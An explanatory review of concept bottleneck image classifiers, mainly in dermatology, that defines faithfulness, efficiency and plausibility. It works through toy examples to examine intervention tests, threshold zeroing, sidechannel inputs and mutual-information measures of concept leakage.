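# Faithfulness, efficiency and plausibility of explanations in concept-based image classifiers

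## What are concept-based image classifiers, and what do faithfulness, efficiency and plausibility mean?

A concept-based image classifier is a machine-learning model that first predicts which named visual features, called *concepts*, are present in an image, then uses them to predict the class label. For a close-up of a mole, the concepts might be "atypical pigment network" and "blue-whitish veil", and the label "melanoma". For a photograph of a bird, they might be "curved beak" and "black wing", and the label a species. The predicted concepts form a readable list that serves as the explanation for the label, whereas an ordinary deep neural network goes straight from pixels to label through millions of parameters that people can't interpret.

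Much of the interest comes from medicine. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed more than 200 papers on medical models with built-in explanations. They argue for such models because explanations computed after a network has been trained may not match what the network did. Making the explanation part of the model's computation should avoid this problem, but that needs to be tested. Papers on these models often report tests of three qualities, *faithfulness* (whether the explanation reflects how the model decided), *efficiency* (what resources it requires) and *plausibility* (whether it convinces people who know the field). These terms need careful definition, especially "efficiency", whose meaning has changed from one paper to the next.

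### From image to concepts to label

The standard form of the design comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The idea was older, but end-to-end networks had overtaken the early versions in accuracy. Koh and colleagues write the model as

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image. The concept predictor g turns x into k concept scores, one number per concept, and the label head f turns those scores into the predicted label ŷ. The model is called a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) because f receives only the scores, so the image can affect the label only through them.

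It is easy to build one from an existing network. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to exactly k units and added a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the human annotation for one concept. Training therefore needs each image's pixels, label and concept annotations, but at test time the model needs only the pixels. The label head is usually small. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for birds and a three-layer network for knee x-rays.

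They compared three ways of training the two parts.

In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concept annotations from images, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true annotations. The two are combined only at test time, when f receives g's imperfect scores instead of the true annotations it was trained on.

*Sequential* training fits g in the same way, but then fits f on the scores that g produces, so the label head can adapt to a concept that g predicts badly.

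*Joint* training fits both parts at once. It minimises, over all training images, the sum

label loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c)

where y is the true label, c the concept annotations and λ a positive number that the developer picks. A large λ holds the scores close to the annotations, and in the limit the result is the sequential model. As λ shrinks towards zero the concept loss drops out, and what remains is an ordinary network that happens to have a narrow layer in it.

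Joint training looks like the best choice for label accuracy. On the bird task, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for a standard network. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee x-rays, where the joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the standard network.

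However, joint training lets the label loss change the concept scores. Experiments in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) suggest that a joint model learns information about the label beyond what the concepts express, while the independent and sequential schemes do not train the concept predictor to do so. A score named "blue-whitish veil" might then partly encode other information about melanoma. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it is a major reason to test faithfulness in a model that seems transparent by construction.

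### Two variants

A *concept embedding model* gives the label head a learned vector for each concept instead of a single score. The network usually computes two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the concept's predicted probability. A person can still correct the model by replacing the blend with just the "present" or "absent" vector. The vectors can hold far more information than whether a concept is present, which helps accuracy when the concept list is incomplete but makes it harder to tell what information the label head got from any one concept.

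A *post-hoc CBM* starts from a trained network whose weights stay frozen. The developer collects images that do and don't show a concept, finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates the two groups, and uses an image's position along that direction as its concept score. The developer then trains a new label head on these scores. The example images can come from a different dataset, so the developer doesn't need to annotate concepts in the target one. A hybrid version adds a second network alongside the bottleneck to make up for lost accuracy. Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, note that this extra network improves performance but reduces transparency. Koh and colleagues had raised the same problem about any side path from image to label. If someone changes a concept score by hand, the side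 path may still carry the old information about that concept.

### The datasets

Someone has to annotate the concepts, and what "correct" means for a concept score depends on who did it and how. Three datasets recur.

*Derm7pt* holds 1,011 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions). Its concepts follow the seven-point checklist, criteria that dermatologists established for melanoma: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures. Papers on concept-based models often use only the 827 images that show either melanoma or a nevus (a benign mole).

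*SkinCon* contains 3,230 images of skin disease from two older collections, annotated for 48 concepts such as papule, plaque, ulcer and crust. Wang and colleagues report that two dermatologists annotated the images. Because many of the concepts are rare, both Wang and colleagues and Bie, Luo and Chen (2024), in *MICA*, kept only the 22 that appear in at least 50 images. Both papers credit SkinCon's annotations to experts, but neither identifies who applied the checklist to Derm7pt.

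*CUB-200-2011*, or CUB, is the non-medical benchmark. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. One crowdworker supplied each annotation, and the crowdworkers were not birders. The labels are noisy, since one person may call a belly red and another may call it rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the attribute "black wings", every crow photograph is given that attribute. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112.

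The vote removes noise, but it also makes each annotation describe the species instead of the photograph. The annotations therefore ignore differences between males and females, between adults and juveniles, and between birds that face the camera and birds behind a branch. Because the species determines all 112 concepts, a model could in principle get near-perfect *concept accuracy* (the share of its concept predictions that match the annotations) by recognising the species and outputting its attributes. A concept bottleneck is meant to work the other way, predicting the species from the concepts. The knee x-rays don't have this problem, because two patients with the same grade can have different concept annotations.

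Hou and colleagues point out that detailed concept annotations require expert labour, and that only a few datasets, with limited numbers of images, have them.

### A worked example

Take a toy CBM for moles, with three concepts from the seven-point checklist and a linear label head. The weights are invented:

melanoma logit = 2.0 × atypical network + 1.5 × blue-whitish veil + 1.0 × irregular streaks − 2.2

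A *logit* is a raw score that the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), turns into a probability. Suppose the concept predictor outputs 0.8 for atypical network, 0.1 for blue-whitish veil and 0.7 for irregular streaks for one image.

| Term | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | 0.8 | 2.0 | +1.60 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.1 | 1.5 | +0.15 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.70 |
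| Constant | | | −2.20 |
| Melanoma logit | | | 0.25 |

A logit of 0.25 corresponds to a probability of about 0.56, so the model narrowly outputs "melanoma". With all three scores at zero, the constant alone would give a probability of about 0.10. The explanation is that the atypical network accounts for most of the increase in the logit, the streaks for some of it, and the veil for almost none.

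An *intervention* means changing a concept score by hand and recomputing the label. If a dermatologist decides that the pigment network is typical and sets that score to 0, the logit falls to −1.35, the probability falls to about 0.21, and the label changes to "nevus".

Papers often show contributions as percentages, which depend on how they are calculated. In the toy example, dividing each contribution by the total of 2.45 gives 65% for the network, 6% for the veil and 29% for the streaks. Bie and colleagues instead multiply each concept's logit by its weight and apply a softmax, which exponentiates each product and then divides each result by their sum. This would give 61%, 14% and 25%, more than doubling the veil's share without any change to the model. Even a veil score of zero, which adds nothing to the logit, would receive a share of about 13%.

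The table describes the label head exactly, because the label head is that sum. Its bigger limitation is that it doesn't show why the concept predictor produced 0.8. The predictor is still a deep network, and it may have responded to an atypical pigment network or to a ruler at the edge of the photograph.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of this literature takes its definitions of plausibility and faithfulness, directly or indirectly, from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

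An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Their example is a system with an extra component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification for each decision. Its justifications will read well, but nothing ties them to the decisions. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. For example, a judge might read a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, find the stated reasons sensible, and mistake them for the actual reasons.

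The mole classifier can fail in the same way. A dermatologist who reads "melanoma, mostly because of the atypical network" will probably find that reasonable, even if the 0.8 came from the ruler. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If training had given blue-whitish veil a *negative* weight, so that the veil counted against melanoma, an explanation that showed this would look wrong to any dermatologist, but it would be faithful and well worth having.

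Jacovi and Goldberg draw three strict rules from this distinction. Measures of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because someone who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. They also should not use correct answers supplied by humans, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should look wrong. Finally, a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" is unproven until someone tests it, using the same tests that apply to explanations added afterwards. This last rule applies to concept bottleneck models.

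Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, but they identified three assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so erasing the important parts should change the output. They don't necessarily endorse the third assumption. In the toy example, it holds exactly for the label head, which adds up separate terms, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for the concept predictor.

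They also argue against classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so anyone who looks hard enough can nearly always find a case where the two disagree. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs.

### How the three qualities came together

Bie and colleagues assessed faithfulness, plausibility (which they also call "understandability") and efficiency together in their paper on MICA, citing several earlier papers as inspiration. MICA diagnoses skin lesions by matching images with clinical concepts at several levels of detail, then passing concept scores to a linear label head. Wang and colleagues later assessed their Concept Complement Bottleneck Model on the same three qualities, citing Koh and colleagues and MICA. Both papers come from the Hong Kong University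 of Science and Technology and share an author, Hao Chen. This set of three therefore looks more like one group's convention than a standard of the field, though the individual qualities have a longer history.

One of MICA's sources is *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022), which sets out five criteria for explanations, drawing on a study in which 30 neurosurgeons used a prototype that grades brain tumours. An explanation should be understandable without technical knowledge and relevant to the way doctors reason. It should be truthful, which here means faithful. It should have "informative plausibility", meaning that it looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong. Finally, it should be computationally efficient enough to arrive within the time a clinician can wait.

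A related paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), bases its criteria partly on Jacovi and Goldberg's work and defines plausibility as users' assessment of how well an explanation agrees with their prior knowledge of the task.

In *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) built a classifier head for general images that gives each concept a relevance score and adds up the concepts' contributions to the label, much as in the mole example. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces the user and faithful if it truly reflects the model's reasoning, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's wording. They say their model already has both qualities, faithfulness "by design" and plausibility "by construction".

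The first claim rests on a proof that setting a concept's relevance score to zero must lower the probability of the class that the concept most favours. The proof covers only the last step, from relevance scores to label. The second claim rests on the training procedure, which penalises the model when its attention differs from a pattern based on domain knowledge, such as which patches of a photograph show which concept. "Plausible" here therefore means trained to agree with annotations, and nobody asked users whether the explanations were convincing.

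The meaning of efficiency changed the most. Jin and colleagues use it for waiting time and computing resources. In MICA it means *label efficiency*, or how well the model still diagnoses when it trains on fewer labels. That is closer to what Rigotti and colleagues call statistical efficiency, the gain in accuracy from concept knowledge when training examples are few. The two Hong Kong papers also differ in which labels they remove. Bie and colleagues cut the training data only in the second stage, after the image encoder has learned from the concept annotations of the whole training set. Wang and colleagues remove fully annotated images, so the concept and diagnosis labels are lost together. Claims of efficiency in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

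Papers also use "understandability" inconsistently. Jin and colleagues separate it from plausibility, while Bie and colleagues treat the two under one heading. Wang and colleagues list "faithfulness, label effectiveness and understandability" in their introduction, with the last term in place of plausibility, but return to plausibility in their results. In the mole example, a dermatologist would easily understand the explanation "Melanoma, because the border is smooth and the colour even", but would find it implausible.

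A more recent framework for medical imaging, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), recommends evaluating plausibility and fidelity (another name for faithfulness) independently. It places understandability under *usefulness*, along with relevance to the clinical task. Whether an explanation leads to better decisions is separate from its faithfulness, efficiency and plausibility, since it can convince a doctor without improving the diagnosis.

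The table sets out the three qualities, with efficiency in the sense of labels.

| Quality | Question asked | What the answer is compared with | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation match how the model reached its label? | The model's own behaviour, for instance after an intervention | Anyone who can run and alter the model; expert opinion is no substitute |
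| Plausibility | Does the explanation convince people, or agree with what they would have said? | Human knowledge, as ratings or annotations | Clinicians, annotators and other users |
| Efficiency (labels) | How many labels does the model need to perform well? | The same model with all its labels, or a rival model with equally few | The developer, by retraining on less data |

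## Does the predicted label depend on the concept scores?

In the mole example, the model outputs "melanoma" and the explanation gives the atypical network as the main reason. If the explanation is right, removing the atypical network should make the model less likely to predict melanoma. Researchers commonly test faithfulness with interventions like this one.

Researchers intervene by replacing a wrong score with the true value, setting a correct score to its opposite, or setting every score above a threshold to zero. The table shows these edits applied to the toy model, whose scores were 0.8 for atypical network, 0.1 for blue-whitish veil and 0.7 for irregular streaks.

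| Edit | Melanoma logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Set network to 0 | −1.35 | 0.21 |
| Set veil to 1 | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Zero every score above 0.75 (network) | −1.35 | 0.21 |
| Zero every score above 0.5 (network, streaks) | −2.05 | 0.11 |
| Zero every score above 0.05 (all three) | −2.20 | 0.10 |

Setting the network score to 0 is a replacement if the network is really typical, and a reversal if it is atypical. The calculation is the same in both cases, but over many images, setting scores to their true values should make the model more accurate, and setting them to false values should make it less accurate.

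### Replacing and reversing scores

Koh and colleagues introduced the replacement test. They simulated an expert who supplies the true value of any concept on request, and corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen using separate images. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

They also ran the test on a joint model trained with a very small λ, so that the concept annotations had little influence on it. Using the true concept values slightly increased this model's error, because its label head had learned to use scores that didn't match the annotations (leakage is one possible cause). This is arguably the most useful result in the experiment, because it shows that true values can raise the error as well as lower it.

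A bigger gain from correcting concept scores doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are more faithful. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label head with a linear one, corrections helped less, even though both versions were about equally accurate before the corrections. They could not explain why.

In the sequential and joint bird models, the label head receives concept logits, which have no upper or lower limit, so there is no obvious number for "present". Koh and colleagues corrected concepts by setting each logit to its 95th percentile over the training images for "present" and its 5th for "absent". Corrections worked less well on these models than on the independent one. When they rebuilt the joint model so that its label head received probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The bird annotations also describe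 the species rather than the individual photograph, so every correction gives the model some information about the correct label.

That last problem is more serious in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which tests a classifier that receives only a text caption of the image. For test images from the 20 classes that the model got wrong most often, the experiment added the top-ranked concept of the true class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. But the experimenter has to know the true class to choose the concept. The gain shows only that the classifier uses the caption, which was already clear because it has no other input. A better test would add a concept that someone had spotted in the image without knowing its class.

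Medical papers have often relied on single cases. Bie and colleagues give two for MICA. In one, they replaced the score for irregular streaks with the true label, and the diagnosis changed from nevus to melanoma, the correct diagnosis. In the other, they set a correct score for irregular dots and globules to 0, and the diagnosis changed from melanoma to nevus. Both changes are in the direction a dermatologist would expect. However, a small change in a score can flip the label if the image is close to the decision boundary. In the toy model, lowering the network score from 0.8 to 0.67 changes the label from "melanoma" to "nevus".

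Counting over a whole test set is better, as Dong, Lin and Yang (2025) did on Derm7pt in *CoPA*. For each concept, their model divides its confidence among named options such as "typical" and "atypical". They corrected one or two wrong concepts per image by setting the confidence in the true option to 1. Separately, they made one or two correct concepts wrong by setting the confidence in the true option to 0 and rescaling the rest.

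| Edit | Concepts changed | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.0% | |
| Correct | 1 | 86.5% | +0.5 |
| Correct | 2 | 87.1% | +1.1 |
| Falsify | 1 | 83.6% | −2.4 |
| Falsify | 2 | 82.8% | −3.2 |

All four changes in accuracy are in the direction expected if the label depends on the concept scores. After Dong and colleagues falsified two of the seven concepts, the number of correct diagnoses fell by about 4%. They conclude that the model relies heavily on its concept predictions, but this seems too strong. Their test set is 15% of 827 images, or about 124, so a change of half a point is less than one image per run. It is also no larger than the standard deviation they report for the unedited accuracy over three runs. Even the largest change, 3.2 points, is only about four images.

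Correcting one concept removed about 4% of the model's errors, and falsifying one removed about 3% of its correct diagnoses. Falsifying appears to have the larger effect mostly because the model made far more correct diagnoses than errors.

Setting concept scores to true or false values is more informative when researchers use it to compare models. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, reasoned that a model whose label head can bypass the concepts should respond less to both kinds of edit. They tested a standard CBM, a concept embedding model, and a CBM with an extra training term that groups the network's internal filters by concept. On birds, true values helped the concept embedding model less than the other two, and it lost less accuracy than the model with the extra term when they falsified every concept. Results on animals and faces were similar. This fits the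 worry that a concept embedding model's vectors carry information that edits don't change. However, each curve comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues describe the result as responsiveness, not a measurement of leakage.

### Zeroing every score above a threshold

Bie and colleagues also tested MICA by setting every concept score above a threshold to zero and recomputing the diagnoses. Accuracy fell as they lowered the threshold. They take this as evidence that the predicted concepts faithfully explain the model's decisions.

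Wang and colleagues repeated the test with eight thresholds on four datasets: Derm7pt, SkinCon, BrEaST (254 ultrasound images of breast lesions) and LIDC-IDRI (2,635 lung nodules cut from CT scans). They measured accuracy, the F1 score and the *AUC*, which for two classes is the chance that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. All three measures generally fell as the threshold fell, and at very low thresholds the AUC dropped to 50%, which is no better than guessing. On BrEaST and LIDC-IDRI the curves fluctuated at high thresholds. Wang and colleagues suggest that BrEaST is too small for the model to learn the concepts robustly, and that LIDC-IDRI's concepts, which are graded rather than yes-or-no, are less useful for diagnosis. They conclude that the model relies heavily on its concept scores and that its explanations are faithful.

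This result follows from the architecture of a strict bottleneck, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The label head receives only the concept scores. If every score is zero, the label head gets the same input for every image and must produce the same output. In the toy model, every mole would get a melanoma probability of 0.10. A model that gives every image the same probability can't rank them, so its AUC is 50%.

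Results are slightly harder to predict at higher thresholds. Zeroing a misleading score can improve the diagnosis, which may partly explain the result on BrEaST. But with a linear label head, the change in the logit is still the weight times the score, which anyone can calculate from the weights beforehand.

The test also does not use the names of the concepts. If the labels "blue-whitish veil" and "irregular streaks" were swapped in the toy model and the numbers stayed the same, zeroing would give the same curve. The curve would also be the same if the network score of 0.8 came from a ruler at the edge of the photograph.

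An experiment in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) is the clearest case. The method rewrites the output of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, as a sum of concept contributions. To test faithfulness, the paper subtracts the largest contributions from a class's logit and reports how far the logit drops, which is the amount subtracted. In the toy model, this would mean subtracting the network's 1.60 and finding that the logit is 1.60 lower.

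*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can classify well even when its concept names are meaningless or irrelevant to the images. Bottlenecks whose "concepts" were random strings of letters, or terms from Roman law, still got more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class set of everyday photographs.

The reason is simple algebra. In many recent models, both the step from image features to concept scores and the step from scores to label are linear. If z is the vector of image features, W₁ the first set of weights and W₂ the second, then

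label logits = W₂(W₁z) = (W₂W₁)z

The two steps are equivalent to a single linear classifier. As long as there are enough scores to preserve the useful information in z, their names make little difference. A model whose concepts were terms from Roman law would easily pass the zeroing test because its label depends on its scores, even though those scores don't mean anything.

Zeroing the concept scores can still serve as a check on the software. If a paper claims a strict bottleneck but the AUC stays at 70% with every score at zero, other information is reaching the classifier. That is useful to know, but it is a much weaker finding than showing that an explanation is faithful.

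### Keeping or removing the top concepts

Two related tests evaluate the explanation's ranking of concepts. The *sufficiency* test keeps only the few concepts with the largest contributions and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The *comprehensiveness* test removes those concepts and checks whether the prediction changes.

In the toy model, the atypical network is the top concept. Removing it changes the label to "nevus", so the explanation seems to do well on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the network gives a logit of −0.60 and a probability of 0.35, so the label is still "nevus" and the network isn't sufficient by itself. The network and streaks together give 0.52 and restore "melanoma".

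In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,790 bird photographs from CUB. Their model scores the image and the class name on the same concepts, multiplies each pair of scores, and adds up the five largest products. They compared the top concepts with concepts drawn at random from those that contributed positively to the prediction.

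| Dataset (accuracy with no edit) | Concepts kept or removed | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (81.7%) | 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| | 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| | 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |
| CUB (76.5%) | 1 | 40.4% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% |
| | 3 | 72.6% | 57.2% | 7.6% | 27.2% |
| | 5 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

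The random comparison improves on the zeroing curves. It is also fairly strict, because a typical prediction has only about ten active concepts and a random choice will often include some of the top ones.

Still, some of these results follow from the model's design. Keeping the top five concepts preserves full accuracy because the model only ever adds up five contributions. Removing the largest terms from a sum will also usually do more damage than removing random ones. But the table does show that the decisions depend mostly on a few concepts. Three are enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy on ImageNet, so a short explanation leaves out little of what the label head used.

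The comparison would be a harder test for explanations that aren't taken directly from the sum, such as MICA's softmax percentages. Their displayed ranking could differ from the real one, so removing the "top" concepts might affect the prediction no more than removing random ones. But like zeroing, neither test involves the concepts' names.

### What zero stands for

On a scale from 0 to 1, a concept score of 0 means that the concept is absent, not that its presence is unknown, so zeroing a score doesn't remove the concept from the decision as intended.

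The difference affects the result. Suppose the average network score over all moles is 0.3. Replacing a mole's score with this average shows what the toy model would do without information about the network, and gives a melanoma probability of 0.32. Replacing it with 0 gives 0.21, because the label head then treats the mole as having no atypical network, which counts against melanoma. The zeroing curves combine the effect of removing information about a concept with the effect of marking it absent. Zeroing also creates combinations that hardly occur in real images, where every strong feature has vanished and the weak ones remain.

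Setting a concept's logit to 0 gives it a probability of 50%, so the edit makes the concept uncertain. In Wang and colleagues' equations, the label head receives raw scores, and only the training loss converts them to probabilities. If they zeroed those raw scores, their test made the concepts uncertain rather than absent. Two zeroing curves may therefore come from different edits.

Shi and colleagues had the same problem with true values. When they replaced all of a model's image scores with yes-or-no concept labels, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 49.4% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 58.6% on CUB. These drops may not mean that the model failed the replacement test, because the labels came from an automatic object detector, and any concept that it missed or was not set to detect counted as absent.

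To help separate the possible causes, they made a second edit that kept the model's own scores for the detected concepts and zeroed the rest. Accuracy was 50.7% on ImageNet and 52.5% on CUB, about as low as after the first edit. So the false zeros seem to cause much of the drop in accuracy, even when the other scores are unchanged.

### When the label head has other inputs

Everything so far assumes that the label head receives only the named concept scores, which is not true of some versions of two of the medical models.

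Bie and colleagues also describe a version of MICA without a bottleneck, which puts the label head directly on the image encoder. They argue that it still imitates the path from image to concept to diagnosis, because they trained the encoder on concept annotations. But its concept scores no longer feed into the diagnosis, so editing them doesn't change it. Koh and colleagues had already made this point about networks that predict concepts and labels side by side.

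This version is also more accurate, with 83.9% on Derm7pt compared with 82.2% for the version with a bottleneck. The intervention results can only apply to the version with the bottleneck, so MICA's best accuracy and its faithfulness results come from different versions of the model. When Dong and colleagues compare CoPA with MICA, the figures they list for MICA match the version without a bottleneck.

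Wang and colleagues' model has a subtler version of the problem. It learns unnamed concepts, which have no annotations, as well as named ones, and the label head receives both kinds of score. Wang and colleagues generally use as many unnamed concepts as there are classes, reasoning that a model needs at least that many features to tell the classes apart. With that many, the label head could, in principle, predict the diagnosis from the unnamed scores alone.

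They don't say whether the zeroing test covered the unnamed scores. The AUC of 50% suggests that it did, or that they tested a version of the model without those scores, since scores that still varied between images would normally rank the images better than chance. If they left the unnamed scores in place, the result would mean that those scores carried almost no diagnostic information on their own.

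Suppose the toy model also has a fourth, unnamed score with a weight of 3, and that this score is 1 for our mole. The melanoma probability is now 0.96. Setting the network score to 0 lowers it to 0.84, and setting all three named concept scores to 0 lowers it to 0.69. Each edit changes the probability, but the label stays "melanoma" because the unnamed score is enough to decide it.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a test for concept-based models that also use an extra input. The test leaves the named concepts unchanged and replaces the extra input with something that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same. A score of 100% means that replacing the extra input never changed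 a label.

Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy did badly on this measure, even when the task was adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts contain everything the model needs. They also point out that a model can respond strongly to interventions and still get a lot of its information from the extra input. Ordinary intervention tests can therefore miss the problem.

Penalising reliance on the extra input during training improved the score, sometimes with very little loss of accuracy. In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity looks young, many of the largest weights originally belonged to unnamed inputs. With the penalty, the large weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%.

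### Which versions of the test can fail

An intervention test is informative only if a bad model could fail it. Replacing concept scores with their true values meets this standard because it brings in information from outside the model, and Koh and colleagues' weakly supervised joint model failed this test. Zeroing all the scores in a strict bottleneck doesn't meet the standard.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives other examples from a benchmark of artificial robot images, where the experimenters know which concepts determine the label. Correcting uncertain concepts made most models more accurate when the concept set was good, but it could make them less accurate when an automated method had chosen the concepts. One model, ProbCBM, gained little from corrections to concepts that it couldn't recognise. It represents "present" and "absent" as two learned vectors, and a correction swaps one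 for the other, but for those concepts the two vectors had become almost identical.

The replacement test conflicts somewhat with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that measures of faithfulness should not use correct answers supplied by humans. The rule makes sense for the label, but a concept score has a name, and the only way to check the name is to ask someone what the image shows. The test is best seen as a check on whether the label head uses each score in the sense its name suggests. It gives less information about how the model arrived at the score.

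Controls with the wrong concept names can test this more directly. Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare accuracy with a relevant concept set to accuracy with an irrelevant one. If the accuracy is the same, the classification does not depend on the concepts' meanings.

Shi and colleagues edited the concept scores in a single trained model. They first added a moderate fixed amount to the score of every concept that the detector had found in an image. This increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. Then they made the same number of edits with the concept labels shuffled, so that finding a curved beak might raise the score for a red wing. With these edits, accuracy was 81.1% on ImageNet and only 53.5% on CUB. A model with meaningless scores should respond about equally to both kinds of edit.

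The concept labels may have given away information about the true class. For each training image, the detector looked only for concepts from the list for that image's true class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, raising the scores of the detected concepts also gave the model a strong hint about the class, and shuffling removed that hint along with the concepts' meaning. Repeating the test with labels from people who had seen each image but not its class would settle whether the hint explains the result.

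## Do the concept scores carry information that their names do not mention?

A model's label can depend on its concept scores even when much of the information in those scores is unrelated to the concepts they are named after. For example, suppose two moles both have an atypical pigment network, but one is a melanoma and the other is a nevus. The toy model gives both moles 0.1 for blue-whitish veil and 0.7 for irregular streaks, but it gives them different scores for atypical pigment network.

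| Mole | Network score | Melanoma probability | Probability with network score set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Nevus | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Both network scores are above 0.5, so the model correctly detects the concept in both moles, and both diagnoses are also correct. But the diagnoses differ only because one score is 0.95 and the other is 0.55, and the name "atypical network" doesn't explain that difference. If a dermatologist confirms the network and sets both scores to 1, the label head gets the same input for both moles and outputs "melanoma" for both, so an accurate correction makes one diagnosis wrong.

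The gap may reflect a fainter pigment network in the nevus. It is leakage if the concept predictor picked up signs of melanoma elsewhere in the image and encoded them in the exact value of the pigment network score. Joint training encourages this because moving the score towards the label lowers the label loss, and the concept prediction stays correct as long as the score remains on the right side of 0.5.

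### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with *mutual information*, written I(a; b), which is the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. Their first measure, *concept-task leakage* (CTL), is the extra information that a concept score carries about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

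Here cᵢ is the annotation for concept i, ĉᵢ is the model's score, y is the label and H(y) is the label's entropy, or total uncertainty. A useful concept should carry information about the label, so the formula subtracts I(cᵢ; y) and counts only the excess as leakage. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

Suppose half of the moles are melanomas, so H(y) is 1 bit, and the annotated concept agrees with the label 70% of the time in each class. Its mutual information with the label is

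1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.119 bits

If the predicted concept agrees with the label 90% of the time, the same formula gives 0.531 bits. The leakage is 0.531 − 0.119, or about 0.41 bits.

If the prediction here is a plain yes or no, it must differ from the annotation on at least 20% of the images, so low concept accuracy would reveal the problem. With exact scores, concept accuracy may not reveal it. For example, if the score is above 0.5 exactly when the concept is present, but always takes slightly different values in melanomas and nevi, concept accuracy is 100%. The score is still enough to determine the label for every image, and CTL rises to 0.88.

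The second measure, *inter-concept leakage* (ICL), is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the concepts "network" and "streaks" are each present in half of the moles. If their annotations agree 60% of the time but their predictions agree 80% of the time, the interconcept leakage (ICL) is about 0.25. This redundancy can help a model, because it can predict streaks from the network when it can't detect them directly, but the streaks score then partly reflects the network.

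Parisini and colleagues checked both leakage measures against interventions. They replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true values and compared its label accuracy with that of a label head trained on true values. On one artificial dataset, they compared a model whose label head received probabilities with one whose label head received logits. The two had almost the same concept accuracy (99.3% and 99.5%) and label accuracy (99.0% and 99.1%). After the intervention, the probability model matched the reference label head, while the logit model fell 30 points short. Both leakage measures separated the two models.

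Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images, where CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall between models. ICL was usually a weaker predictor.

Leakage also depended on the training conditions. Raising the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it. Leakage increased when the scores could hold more information than the annotations, as logits can. Removing concepts from the training set increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons.

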